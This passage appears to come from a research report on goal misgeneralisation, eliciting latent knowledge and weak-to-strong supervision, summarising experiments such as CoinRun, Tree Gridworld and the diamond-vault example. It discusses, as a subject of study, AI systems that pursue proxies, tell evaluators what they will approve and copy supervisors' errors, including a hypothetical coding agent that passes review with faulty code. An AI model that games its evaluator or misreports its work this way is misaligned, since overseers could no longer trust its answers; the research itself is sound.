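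Langosco and colleagues tested this on a small grid where each square was a possible goal. One policy reliably went to the square where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave it a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. Another had memorised a route and moved at random when it started anywhere else, and its probability was only 0.07. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the method stops working on anything much larger, because it needs a sensible prior over every possible goal and the sums soon become too large to compute.

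The two definitions can classify the payment system differently. Suppose the coding agent delivers a polished design that double-charges customers, and a small amount of tuning would not have enabled it to avoid the fault. Langosco and colleagues' definition could count this as goal misgeneralisation, since the work is purposeful and the result is bad. Shah and colleagues would call it a lack of ability. Their definition also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning, and it seems the better one for this report.

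### Coins, keys and shields

Langosco and colleagues produced the first demonstrations with deep reinforcement learning, in modified video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. This is still the standard example, used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

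The agent's score alone would not have revealed the failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained in the same way still got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent can get the coin without seeking it, because the coin is often on its way. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent collected almost the same reward with the coin made invisible.

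Langosco and colleagues' agent learned two different proxies from a single reward, so it is too simple to say that it had learned to go right. The agent had an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference to them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been, yet the actor went on through the wall all 114 times it got there.

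In one maze experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When later given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the designer wanted it to seek lines or yellow things, and the training did not distinguish between those goals.

Another maze contained keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a sound strategy. When the proportions were reversed, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the inventory keys displayed in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy like this when it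 is simpler than the intended goal, or when they make progress towards it more often.

Shah and colleagues tested an agent in the same game it had trained on, Monster Gridworld, but with longer episodes. The agent moves around a 14 × 14 grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, and a monster that runs into a shielded agent is destroyed along with the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once there are none. The agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, after which shields were worthless. The 25-step agent kept collecting them, and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

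The agent's rewards contained the information it needed, since apples earned points in training and shields never did. But "collect shields" did well enough over 25 steps that training put little pressure on the agent to replace it. An agent trained on 100 steps, long enough to experience a grid without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

### When the agent's own skill causes the shift

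In Tree Gridworld, Shah and colleagues removed the line between training and testing altogether. An agent lives on a 10 × 10 grid that starts with 10 trees, and it earns one point for each tree it chops down. It never stops learning, and nobody resets the grid. When there are fewer than 10 trees, a new one appears at each step with probability

r = max(r_min, r_max · log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max))

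where n is the number of trees standing, n_max is 10, r_max is 0.3 and r_min is one in a million. With nine trees standing, r is about 0.29, or a new tree every three or four steps. It falls to 0.22 with five trees and 0.09 with one. With none, it is one in a million. Since the agent can't go on chopping trees faster than they grow, the best policy is to hold back when trees are scarce.

The untrained agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so the grid was usually full of trees. It could not have cut them all down even if it had tried. Whether the goal was "chop as fast as possible" or "chop sustainably", the agent therefore had to get better at reaching trees and cutting them down. Each such improvement correctly earned more reward.

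Then the agent became good at chopping. Its reward climbed to a peak while the number of trees fell, and it kept chopping when only one, two or three were left. The researchers ran 256 copies of the grid, and most lost every tree. The agent then earned almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees alone, and both the trees and the reward recovered. By the end it rarely chopped when there were six or fewer trees, chopped readily when there were seven or more, and usually had between six and nine standing.

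To follow the change, Shah and colleagues measured the agent's "affinity" for trees at each number n. They put the current policy π on a test grid where trees grew back at once, recorded its reward ρ over 200 steps, and compared it with a random policy and a greedy one:

affinity = (ρ_π − ρ_random) / (ρ_greedy − ρ_random)

An affinity score of 0 means the agent chops no more than a random policy would, and 1 means it chops like the greedy policy. Just before the collapse, affinity was well above zero even with one to three trees. After the recovery, it was close to zero with that few trees.

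One objection is that the agent simply hadn't finished learning. Shah and colleagues reply that it already had the relevant ability, which they describe as chopping trees at a given speed, and used it for the wrong goal. That is fair as far as speed goes, but an agent that has never seen a grid without trees may also lack the ability to foresee one.

The coding agent's early training has the same structure. While it could write only small fixes, it had to become a better programmer both to serve the client and to please the reviewer. It gets the payment system because it improved, so its own progress leads to the jobs on which the two rules differ. The tree-chopping agent recovered because a bare grid gave no reward, whether or not anyone was watching, and because a few trees eventually grew back. When the researchers set r_min to zero, it never recovered. The coding agent, by contrast, gets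 the same reward for a system that double-charges customers as for a good one if the engineer approves it.

### Why the simpler goal can win

All these demonstrations leave open which goal an agent will learn when several fit. Langosco and colleagues suspected that simplicity matters, and Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, have given this idea a mathematical form. They measure a policy's regret G, the amount by which its average return falls short of the best possible. They also measure its complexity λ, which depends on how much room there is around its parameters: λ is low if many nearby settings do about equally well. For an idealised learner that has seen n trajectories, they prove that its confidence gathers where the quantity

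F = nG + λ log n

is lowest. A simple policy with regret G₁ and complexity λ₁ therefore beats a better but more complex one, with G₂ and λ₂, as long as

λ₂ − λ₁ > (n / log n) · (G₁ − G₂)

The factor n / log n grows with experience, so the better policy eventually wins if it does better on the training situations. But if the two policies do equally well there, the right-hand side is zero for every n. The simpler policy keeps its advantage however long training continues, so another thousand invoice fixes would not help the engineer.

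Elliott and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in a real network that steered a mouse towards cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. If the cheese is always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse learns to head for that corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. They placed the cheese at random in some episodes and in the corner in the others, and the mouse's policy developed in jumps. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability. Later it headed for the corner but passed through the cheese if that was on the way, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the estimated complexity of these three policies averaged 28, 126 and 329 respectively. If training had ended while the mouse was still heading for the corner, the result would have been a capable agent with the wrong goal.

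The proof concerns an idealised learner, and Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that exactly how it relates to the way developers train networks is an open question. Simplicity can also favour the intended goal. "Write what the reviewer will approve" may not be simpler than "write what the client wants", because the learner would also have to learn the reviewer's blind spots.

### What earlier training leaves behind

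Developers usually train an agent in several stages, and what it learns in early stages can affect which goal it learns in later ones. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 108 agents in simple mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on only one such goal, and the other 96 went through a second stage with a goal chosen from eight objects. Brown and Young then tested every agent in mazes containing each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes the agents had never seen. They ran each pair 100 times and recorded which object the agent reached first.

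Nothing in the agents' training rewarded a consistent ranking of objects, so they could have behaved erratically. To test for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the agent's chance of choosing object A over object B depended only on the difference between the two objects' scores. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. That figure excludes near-ties and covers 298 agents, including 190 that had trained with a distracting second object in the maze.

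The agents' preferences also depended on their earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue things and diamonds much more than one trained only on the cross. If the two goals shared a feature, the earlier one could block new learning. After training on a red diamond, training on a red cross mostly strengthened the preference for red, and the agent ended up with a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent that had started with them.

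These effects were regular enough to predict. Brown and Young modelled the chance that an agent goes to an object as σ(φ · Sw), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, φ lists the object's features, w holds ten numbers that change in training, and S represents how readily the network picks up each feature and which ones it confuses. They simulated how training changes w, and the average divergence between predicted and actual choices was 0.151. Random guessing gave 0.368, and a version of the model that used only the last stage of training gave 0.204. A version that ignored only the order of the stages gave 0.153, so the order of training mattered much less than its content.

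This is encouraging because it suggests people may one day predict an agent's goals from its training history. So far it works for one type of network in one type of maze, with one run for each training history. Brown and Young attribute the agents' strong preference for shape over colour to that type of network.

Earlier training can also affect what a language model learns from later examples. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of five ships to send on a trading run, either by following a charter of rules or by taking the cheapest crew. The researchers first trained copies of a model on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of invented documents. One copy's documents described dispatchers who follow the charter, and another's described dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies then trained on the same 8,192 examples,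 in which the charter and the profit motive always led to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second took the profitable option 92% of the time.

A few examples were then enough to outweigh the documents. The researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases where the motives conflicted and the answer went against the documents. After this, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model's rate fell from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the altered charter model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

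The result is encouraging if someone can supply 164 cases in which the right and wrong goals differ, along with the right answers, but worrying if 2% of the answers are wrong in the same direction. The documents also had less effect when Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of worked examples. In a different model, without written reasoning, reading about the charter raised charter-following by only 8%, compared with 34% with examples, and the model mostly chose profit either way.

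### Training as selection

A developer may picture training as gradually improving one policy. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, consider what happens if a model is closer to a mixture of several, so that training mainly changes how often each one appears. They write the mixture as

π_w(y | x) = Σ_i w_i π_i(y | x)

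where x is the prompt, y is the response, and w_i is the share of the time the model responds according to policy π_i.

They built such a mixture from two policies, Alice and Bob. Every prompt was a multiple-choice science question labelled "A" or "B". Alice answered the A questions correctly and refused the B questions, while Bob did the reverse. The questions were the same under both labels. After fine-tuning on examples of both policies, a small language model responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A questions and fell from 0.40 to 0 on B questions.

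The model had come to respond as Alice nearly every time, and Alice refuses B questions. It had not forgotten any science, since it could answer the same questions under the other label. It had not learned much either, because the original model already scored 0.65. When trained on B questions instead, it came to respond mostly as Bob.

Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse a simplified version in which the policies are fixed and training adjusts only their shares. Let r_i be the average reward of policy i on the training tasks, and r̄ the average reward of the whole mixture. Each share depends on an adjustable number η_i, with w_i proportional to exp(η_i). Following the gradient of the reward changes that number at the rate

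dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − r̄)

Policies that do better than the mixture gain ground, and those that do worse lose it. The first part of their proposition is that the share of every policy with less than the highest reward goes to zero. The second part concerns policies i and j that tie for the highest reward r*. The logarithm of the ratio w_i / w_j changes at the rate (w_i − w_j)(r* − r̄). This rate is positive if i started out more common, so the ratio keeps growing while any worse policies remain.

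Suppose the coding agent began as a mixture of policies that included the client rule and the reviewer rule, and that both rules earned full approval on small patches. Training would remove the policies that write bad code. It would also make the more common of the two rules even more common, regardless of what that rule would lead to on the payment system. The mathematics shows how approval could rise while training entrenches a rule that nobody has tested, although it applies strictly only to fixed policies, and a real network also changes in other ways.

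More recent training data may not solve this. In another experiment, questions were labelled by year, and each of three policies answered questions up to its cutoff (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions made the 2025 policy dominant, and training on 2026 questions then made the 2026 policy dominant. Accuracy on 2027 questions was zero throughout. Barzdukas and colleagues describe their constructions as artificial and offer them as proof that such failures can exist.

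### Demonstrations built to fail

Most of these researchers set out to produce the failure. Langosco and colleagues deliberately fixed the coin on the right, and Barzdukas and colleagues taught their model to refuse before reinforcement learning began. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralisation, and that these reveal little about how likely it is in practice. A critic can fairly object that even a large number of such demonstrations would not show how often the failure occurs.

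Some cases arose without anyone planning them, such as the sphere-visiting agent that kept following a bad partner. Shah and colleagues cite two more from medical imaging. One classifier was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, and another rated pneumonia more likely in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. Shah and colleagues also discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its developers had trained it to be harmless. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and applied this to harmful ones. But the people rating its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice directly. Even with a real system and a known training procedure, it can be hard to tell whether the model generalised badly or training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

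Systems also often generalise correctly. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten worked examples of sums with two unknown quantities, in which the model asked for each value and then gave the result. It handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. The model may have learned the goal of always asking something first, although its instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known.

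Shah and colleagues suggest estimating the frequency by varying, one at a time, features that stayed fixed throughout training and counting how often the agent turns out to have the wrong goal. Brown and Young's study comes closest to this, since they tested every combination of their objects instead of picking the ones that failed. Nobody has made such a count for a frontier model on realistic work. The critic is therefore right that these experiments don't justify expecting the coding agent to have learned the reviewer rule, but they don't justify expecting it to have learned the client rule either.

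### Training on the missing cases

Training on more varied situations is an effective remedy in these small environments. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the failure. In Shah and colleagues' version, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Sometimes a larger share is needed. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can still do badly on the true goal. They prove that ordinary training may fail when such levels are rare. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops at any policy within ε of the best average return. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing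 on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing one, so it loses at most α on average. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at this policy, which may do very badly once distinguishing levels become common.

Their alternative is to train against an adversary that chooses the levels. For a level θ, the regret of a policy π is the gap between the best achievable return and its own:

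G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

In minimax regret training, the adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and the agent learns to make that worst case as small as possible. If the agent ignores the cheese and heads for the corner, the adversary can raise regret by putting the cheese somewhere else. Because the policy can see which level it is in, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every level, and its return is within ε of the best possible on any later mix of those levels.

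Existing methods only approximate this. When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training failed until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, while all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The strongest of them, which could edit levels and knew the best achievable return exactly, succeeded at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But when the same method had to estimate the best achievable return in the keys-and-chests maze, it did worse than ordinary training. High returns on the distinguishing levels were hard to find by chance, so the estimates were poor and the adversary chose the wrong levels.

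Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train on the levels that expose the proxy once the adversary has identified them, and that the reward is correct on those levels. They don't require the designer to know the proxy or those levels in advance. They add that in practice a reward function may well be wrong in exactly such corner cases.

Other remedies relax only part of this condition. The method in *CoinRun* let an agent keep learning, without reward information, on levels where the coins had been moved. The agent turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind, but someone still had to supply those levels. Shah and colleagues discuss keeping many policies that fit the training data and asking a human whenever the policies disagree. This would catch the problem in the payment system if one of the policies handled simultaneous payments differently, but the question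 would go to an engineer who can't tell which policy is right.

Developers could plant double-charging faults in practice systems, reward the coding agent for removing them, and have another model search for the systems on which the agent does worst. This would favour the client rule over the reviewer rule for the kinds of fault they planted, because they know where those faults are. The reward could still be wrong for faults that nobody thought to plant.

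## Learning the judge instead of the thing judged

The engineer could ask the coding agent about faults that nobody planted instead of hunting for them herself, with a question such as "Can this system ever charge a customer twice?" The agent wrote the 60,000 lines, so it may have worked out what happens when two payments arrive in the same millisecond, even though she can't. How much she learns from its answer depends on how it learned to answer questions. If people graded its answers, they could reliably grade only the ones they could check, so the agent may have learned to say what such a grader would believe.

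Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Latent knowledge is what an AI system knows about things that the people questioning it can't observe. A solution would be a way to train a capable system to report what it believes, even when nobody can check.

### The vault and the camera

Christiano and colleagues describe an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner watches the room through a camera. A predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The system uses it to compare many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate highly. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage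 would look equally good. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on adding sensors faster than the system finds ways around them.

They argue that the predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted the footage correctly. So they add a reporter, a second part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly about complicated ones.

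Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. Christiano and colleagues describe them by assuming that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which others.

- The direct translator looks up the relevant variables in the predictor's network and converts them into the person's terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports that it is in the thief's bag.
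- The human simulator ignores most of what the predictor has worked out. It takes only the footage and the actions, calculates what a person would conclude from them, and reports that the diamond is on the pedestal.

The direct translator is honest, because it reports what the predictor believes. The human simulator is the original example of an evaluation simulator, a broader term that also covers evaluators other than individual people. If the person is always right in training, the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same score. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would produce.

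### Ten thousand questions

This example uses invented numbers to show how large the difference can become. Suppose the evaluator was right about every question in training, so an honest agent and an evaluation simulator were indistinguishable. The developers then ask both agents 10,000 new yes-or-no questions. The evaluator is right about all 9,000 easy questions but only 400 of the 1,000 hard ones. The honest agent happens to know every answer, and the evaluator approves any answer she believes.

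| | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions answered correctly | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Hard questions answered correctly | 1,000 | 400 |
| Overall accuracy | 100% | 94% |
| Answers the evaluator approves | 94% | 100% |

A developer comparing the two agents by approval would choose the simulator. All 600 of its errors are on hard questions, where it does worse than a coin toss. An evaluator can easily be this wrong if the hard cases resemble easy ones. For example, code with a rare timing fault can read like careful code.

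Checking a random sample would quickly expose the simulator if someone had the true answers. The chance that it gets 50 out of 50 questions right is 0.94⁵⁰, or less than 5%. But the developers are short of true answers to the hard questions. If they sample only from questions they can settle, they draw from the 9,000 easy ones, on which the two agents look the same.

### Trying to separate the two with better data

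Christiano and colleagues looked for training data on which the two reporters would differ. They used a game in which a "builder" suggests a training method and a "breaker" looks for any conceivable case in which it fails.

One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. She knows what she did, so her labels are correct even where the observers would be wrong. A reporter that simulates the observers would then lose points, so this method does rule out the simplest simulator. It resembles planting double-charging faults in practice systems.

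The breaker replies with a better simulator. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers check numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred would match the operator's labels, but it would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human knows. Similarly, the coding agent might simulate the best reviewer the profession could supply. It would then report every kind of fault that engineers have thought of, but would call the payment system safe if it had a different kind of fault.

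The builder can also have AI assistants teach people new science, so that the operator's labels reflect a better understanding of the world. The breaker answers that, for some knowledge, training a network to acquire it may take much less effort than producing an explanation people can follow. The predictor could then still use knowledge that the assistants can't explain with reasonable effort.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that will still work for systems far more capable than today's. An engineer choosing between imperfect methods would also want to know how likely each case is, which this test does not estimate.

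### Honest and truthful answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), turns this informal argument into theorems. It uses causal influence diagrams, graphs in which circles represent facts about the world, squares represent the agent's decisions and diamonds represent its reward. An arrow into a circle or a diamond shows what that item depends on, while an arrow into a square shows what the agent can see when it decides.

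One of their examples is close to the coding agent's situation. Let Y be whether a piece of code is correct, D the agent's answer, and E the evaluator's best guess. The agent earns a reward of 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. If the code is simple, the evaluator can see whether it is correct, and an arrow runs from Y to E. If the code contains a subtle fault, she can't observe Y and has to infer it from other evidence. In both cases the reward depends on her guess, because she can't give feedback on something she doesn't know.

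Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the agent's own best guess. Formally, the answer y is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every alternative ŷ

where o is what the agent observes and Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong. Another referee may have perfect linesmen but believe that someone has bribed them. He overrules a correct report, and his call is also honest and wrong.

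The distinction between true and honest answers matters because developers can sometimes reward true answers, but they usually can't see what an agent believes. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, the two coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer, so rewarding correct answers also rewards honest ones. This helps with questions in the training data, but developers want answers to questions outside it.

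### What the theorems establish

Suppose U is the reward developers intend and Ũ is some other reward. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between them if exactly the same policies are optimal for U and for Ũ in every training situation. The two rewards diverge substantially if, in some other situation, every policy optimal for Ũ scores very badly on U.

Their Lemma 1 is that training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent that pursues Ũ, provided the training might output any agent that performs optimally there. The proof uses an agent that pursues Ũ with perfect competence everywhere. In training, its behaviour is optimal for Ũ and therefore also for U, so training might output it. In the other situation, it pursues Ũ just as competently and does very badly by U. This is goal misgeneralisation, and the lemma covers any pair of goals that training does not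 distinguish.

Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to honesty. U rewards the answer most likely to be true, while Ũ rewards the answer the evaluator believes. If the evaluator never makes a mistake in training, the same policies are optimal for both. If she errs in some situation outside training, the two rewards favour different answers there. Training that is indifferent between capable agents may therefore produce an evaluation simulator, even though all the feedback was correct.

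Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who does make mistakes in training, and its conclusion is stronger. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. For example, the engineer might reliably accept code with a certain kind of timing fault. The agent is rewarded for matching her verdict, so an honest answer about such code lowers its reward, and an agent that performs optimally in training must give the answer she believes. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because if she is usually right, the truth is still the best guess about her verdict.

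But optimal performance is a strict condition. If the engineer makes a predictable mistake on one question in a thousand, an honest agent still earns 99.9% of the possible reward, and a real training run might well stop there. An agent could also reach 100% by learning to be honest about everything except that one kind of fault. The proof shows that an optimal agent is dishonest where the engineer's learnable mistakes occur in training, but it doesn't show that the agent will simulate her everywhere.

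### From "may" to "will"

Theorem 5.2 is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent if training is indifferent between honest agents and simulators, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may output either one. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption, and it is compatible with training that produces an honest agent 999 times in 1,000.

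Inductive bias makes real training favor some solutions over others, even when they fit the training data equally well. In the vault example, the predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, so Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that the most natural way to answer is to translate that knowledge into words. A simulator would also have to learn the evaluator's blind spots. But a language model has probably learned much of this already, because it was trained to predict what people write before it was trained to answer questions honestly.

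The theorem also leaves out methods that use a model's internal activity, not just its behaviour. If developers could identify an agent's beliefs in that activity, they could check its answers against them. Friedl and colleagues suggest work of this kind. But access to the internals is not enough. The reporter in the vault example reads the predictor's internal computations, and it can still learn to use only the parts it needs to simulate a person. Developers would also need a way to distinguish the agent's belief about the diamond from its prediction of what the owner will think.

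Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Christiano and colleagues consider a mismatch between the two descriptions one of the hardest parts of the problem, because a system that models the vault in unfamiliar terms may have nothing that corresponds neatly to "the diamond". Relaxing the assumption would probably make honest reporting harder to define and to train.

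### Weak supervisors and strong students

Experiments can show which way networks lean if researchers replace the human evaluator with something whose errors they can check. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI by having small language models supervise large ones. Later studies have largely kept their design, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) summarises in three steps. Researchers train a small model on correct labels and record its accuracy. They train a large model, the student, on labels that the small model produced. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it can do, which gives the ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

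PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In the example with 10,000 questions, the evaluator's accuracy is 94% and the ceiling is 100%. The evaluation simulator has a PGR of 0 and the honest agent has a PGR of 1. A student with a PGR of 0.1 would reach 94.6%, removing 60 of the evaluator's 600 errors.

Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% for some pairs of similar size, but close to zero with the smallest supervisors. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which was the task closest to the coding agent's training.

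Simple changes to training helped on some tasks, but no method worked well on all three. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. On the language datasets, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess, they improved results by training a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one.

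### Which errors a student copies

The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students trained in the ordinary way often agreed with the supervisor at a higher rate than the supervisor was right, which is only possible if they share some errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's labels more closely, even before it had seen every example once. With unlimited data, the same training should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

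Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suspected that copying depended on how easy the errors were to imitate, and tested this on science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, the student could reproduce its answers exactly and barely improved on them. The student did much better than its labels when they were just as inaccurate but the errors were random. When the researchers added random errors to an imitable supervisor's labels, the student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been without them. It had learned the supervisor's own errors but not the added ones, which fits Friedl and colleagues' distinction between random and learnable mistakes.

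Another of their experiments is closer to the case of an evaluator who is always right but can judge only easy work. They trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers and tested them on harder ones. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the training ones, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. This result doesn't hold for every task, since large models trained on easy examples from the language datasets often did well.

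### When students surpass their supervisors

A student model with 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and finish at 75%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains that this can happen because the two models know different things. It measured how similar supervisors and students were before training, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. A later paper, *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), cites this work as evidence that a student's gains depend on both the supervisor's accuracy and how far the supervisor's knowledge complements the student's. It adds that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. The best supervisor for one student can therefore be a poor choice for another.

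Theorists have tied the gain to the student's disagreement with its labels, which they call misfit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the basic result, due to Charikar and colleagues, as

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

where ε is a correction term. If the supervisor's error is 0.16, the misfit is 0.04 and ε is negligible, the student's error is at most 0.12. This looks like a way to measure improvement without knowing any true answers. But such results often assume that the correct rule is among those the student can represent. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, derive a bound for squared error without that assumption:

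student's error ≤ (√supervisor's error + √misfit)²

With the same numbers, the student's error could be as high as 0.36. When the student disagrees with its supervisor, it may have corrected her mistakes or made new ones, and telling these apart requires either a strong assumption or some known correct answers.

Bias in the supervisor is a particular concern. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses what happens when minority groups make up only a small part of the data used to train the supervisor or the student. It proposes retraining the student on the examples the student is most confident about, which is sensible if its confident answers tend to be correct.

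Osooli and colleagues trained pairs of models, each with a weak supervisor and a strong student, on preference data about harmless or helpful answers, using two datasets and four combinations of training methods. They then measured the share of the strong model's errors that it made confidently while the weak model was uncertain. This share was between 0.2% and 7.3% in six of the eight settings, and 16.2% and 45.7% in the other two. They call such errors "blind-spot deception", although the measure detects confident errors, not intent to deceive. Because the weak model was uncertain in these cases, the errors must have come from something other than simple imitation. The share tended to be higher when the strong model's confidence varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Osooli and colleagues treat this correlation as exploratory because it rests on eight settings and one family of models.

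### What pre-training contributes

A student can correct its supervisor only if it has another source of knowledge. For a language model, that source is mostly pre-training, the initial stage in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They took 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from different points in pre-training and trained each to predict which answers people would prefer, using models about a seventh of the size as supervisors.

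Students from the earliest pre-training versions, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did not surpass their supervisors. As pre-training continued, the students' accuracy rose past their supervisors', then levelled off and fluctuated.

Yao and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model in which pre-training gives the student a starting point near the correct answer. If the start is too far away, the student learns nothing useful, even from correct labels. If it is near enough, training pulls the student closer, and its squared distance from the correct answer falls towards a bound of

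7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

Here δ is the step size in training, G reflects random variation in the examples, μ measures how strongly training pulls towards the correct answer, and φ caps the supervisor's bias. Smaller steps shrink the first term but not the second. Doubling φ quadruples the second term. Since this is an upper bound, it doesn't prove that a student must stop there, but the levelling off in the experiments is consistent with it. In a simulation, students that kept training after their best result slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's errors.

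The students also did better when a simple linear classifier could predict the right answer from the pre-trained model's internal activity. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, the classifier's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' results. This is less surprising given that the students were themselves linear classifiers attached to a frozen model, but it still suggests that supervision works best for concepts the model has already learned to represent clearly. A model may have learned what a harmless answer is from millions of texts, but it has no such texts to learn from about faults in designs nobody has built.

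### Where the analogy with people fails

Burns and colleagues acknowledged several differences between a small model and a human supervisor, and the most important one makes their results look too good. Their students had been trained on human writing but not to predict a small language model's mistakes, so copying the supervisor was difficult, and larger students were worse at it. Language models have seen far more human mistakes, including code reviews that missed a fault, so simulating an engineer's review may be among the easier things for them to learn. On the science questions, students did little better than a supervisor they could imitate exactly, which suggests how much this difference matters.

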